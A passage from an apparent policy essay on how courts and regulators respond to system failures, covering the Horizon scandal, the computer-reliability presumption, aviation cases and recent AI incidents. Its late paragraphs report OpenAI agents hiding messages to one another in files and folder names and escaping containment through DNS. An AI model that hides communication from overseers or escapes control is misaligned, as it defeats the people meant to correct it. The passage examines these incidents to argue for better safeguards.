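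The ruling rejects the idea that a company can deploy a system and leave customers to check its answers. It doesn't bind other courts or require any company to test a chatbot. Awards this small would also have little effect by themselves. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses $400 to 1,000 passengers, and 20 of them go to a tribunal and win. At $550 each, including costs, the airline pays $11,000 and keeps $392,000 that it owes the others. A case like Moffatt's can change a company's practice if the company fears bad publicity or a class action, or if it takes the ruling as evidence that its system is faulty.

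### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. This means they don't need an expert to explain every bank statement or phone record when nobody seriously doubts the computer, but it also makes an untested assumption of reliability part of the law.

A 1984 law required proof that a computer was working properly before a court could accept its records as evidence. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, found it impractical. The same year, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases involving Horizon evidence, many for theft or false accounting.

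The accused could not easily challenge the presumption because they needed evidence of faults, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. The Post Office also told many of them that nobody else was having such problems. Each false shortfall therefore looked like the result of dishonesty or carelessness instead of a computer fault.

When a system looks for rare behaviour, many of the resulting accusations can be false even if the system is very accurate. Suppose an airline has a million passengers, of whom 100 claim the same refund twice. Its computer wrongly records a second claim for another 100. The records are right for 99.99% of passengers, but half of the 200 people the airline accuses are innocent. A court that asked only whether the computer usually worked would not learn how many of the accusations were false.

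The magazine Computer Weekly reported on the problems in 2009, and investigators hired by the Post Office raised concerns in 2013. The Post Office ended their contract in 2015. In December 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In 2024, after a television drama brought the scandal to a much larger audience, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the convictions but did not change the presumption. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was still law when the consultation closed in April.

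Restoring the 1984 rule would bring back its old difficulties, since nobody can prove that a large program has no faults. A narrower rule could require a party that relies on a computer record to disclose the system's known errors, its history of changes and any similar complaints. An airline that accused a passenger of claiming twice would then have to reveal whether other passengers had disputed the same kind of record. Courts could still accept simple, undisputed records without an expert.

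### Whether visible failures drive regulation

Many safety rules are written after disasters, but studying only the rules is a poor way to tell how often failures lead to them, because it leaves out the failures that produced none. If 100 serious failures became public and ten led to new rules, every one of those rules would have followed a failure, even though 90 failures led to no rule.

Horizon shows that public evidence of a failure can have little effect for years. Even a fatal crash may not lead a regulator to ground an aircraft. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, the type could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the type in March 2019, after a second crash brought the death toll to 346. The response to invented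 court citations has also been limited, mostly to sanctions against individuals.

In the cases with a fast response, California and Arizona could each withdraw a permission they had already granted, and the harm was easy to see and clearly involved the company's car. With Horizon, the organisation best placed to recognise the failure was also prosecuting the people who reported it. These cases suggest that a visible failure mostly leads authorities to use powers they already have, though a handful of well-known cases can't establish how often this happens.

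The AI cases partly fit this pattern. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for complying with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code for general-purpose models (OpenAI, 2026), so both sets of rules existed before the attack on Hugging Face. California then sued under older, more general laws. The White House Accord and the outside assessments, however, came after a summer of incidents. Political pressure clearly played a part in them, but the participants promised to take these steps and did not need anyone's permission to continue.

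### Rules that fit only the last failure

Rules made after a failure can also be too narrow. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force open from the cabin. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out behind such a door and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. European regulators then advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, but relaxed the advice the following year. The crash shows that a safeguard against one danger can make another worse, though it doesn't prove that the stronger doors were a mistake, since they may have prevented hijackings.

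OpenAI's repairs in early July were also specific to the last failure. Its staff removed a shared login from new research jobs and blocked the known weak points in the software service where agents had been leaving one another messages in files. Within days the agents were writing messages in folder names instead, and the September escape went through DNS. OpenAI notes that it had trained the July agents while the earlier message board and internet access were available. If they had learned during training to look for such routes, closing one would not have stopped them from looking for others.

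Suppose the refund agent has ten weak points, and each has a 1% chance of causing a large loss in a given month. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%. Fixing the one that failed last month reduces that chance only to 8.6%. A limit that halves the damage from any of them would halve the expected loss. In practice, the weak point that just failed is often the most urgent because people or agents have now found it, so the airline should both fix it and add the limit.

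General rules are harder to check than specific ones. An inspector can easily confirm that a company has removed a shared login, but she has much less to test if the rule is to "contain models safely", and a company can claim to have complied with documents alone. Rules about results are a useful compromise. OpenAI's 35-second stop applies however a model escapes, and an outsider could test it by ordering a stop without warning and timing the response. The test should also include an unexpected alert, because staff have to notice the problem and decide to act.
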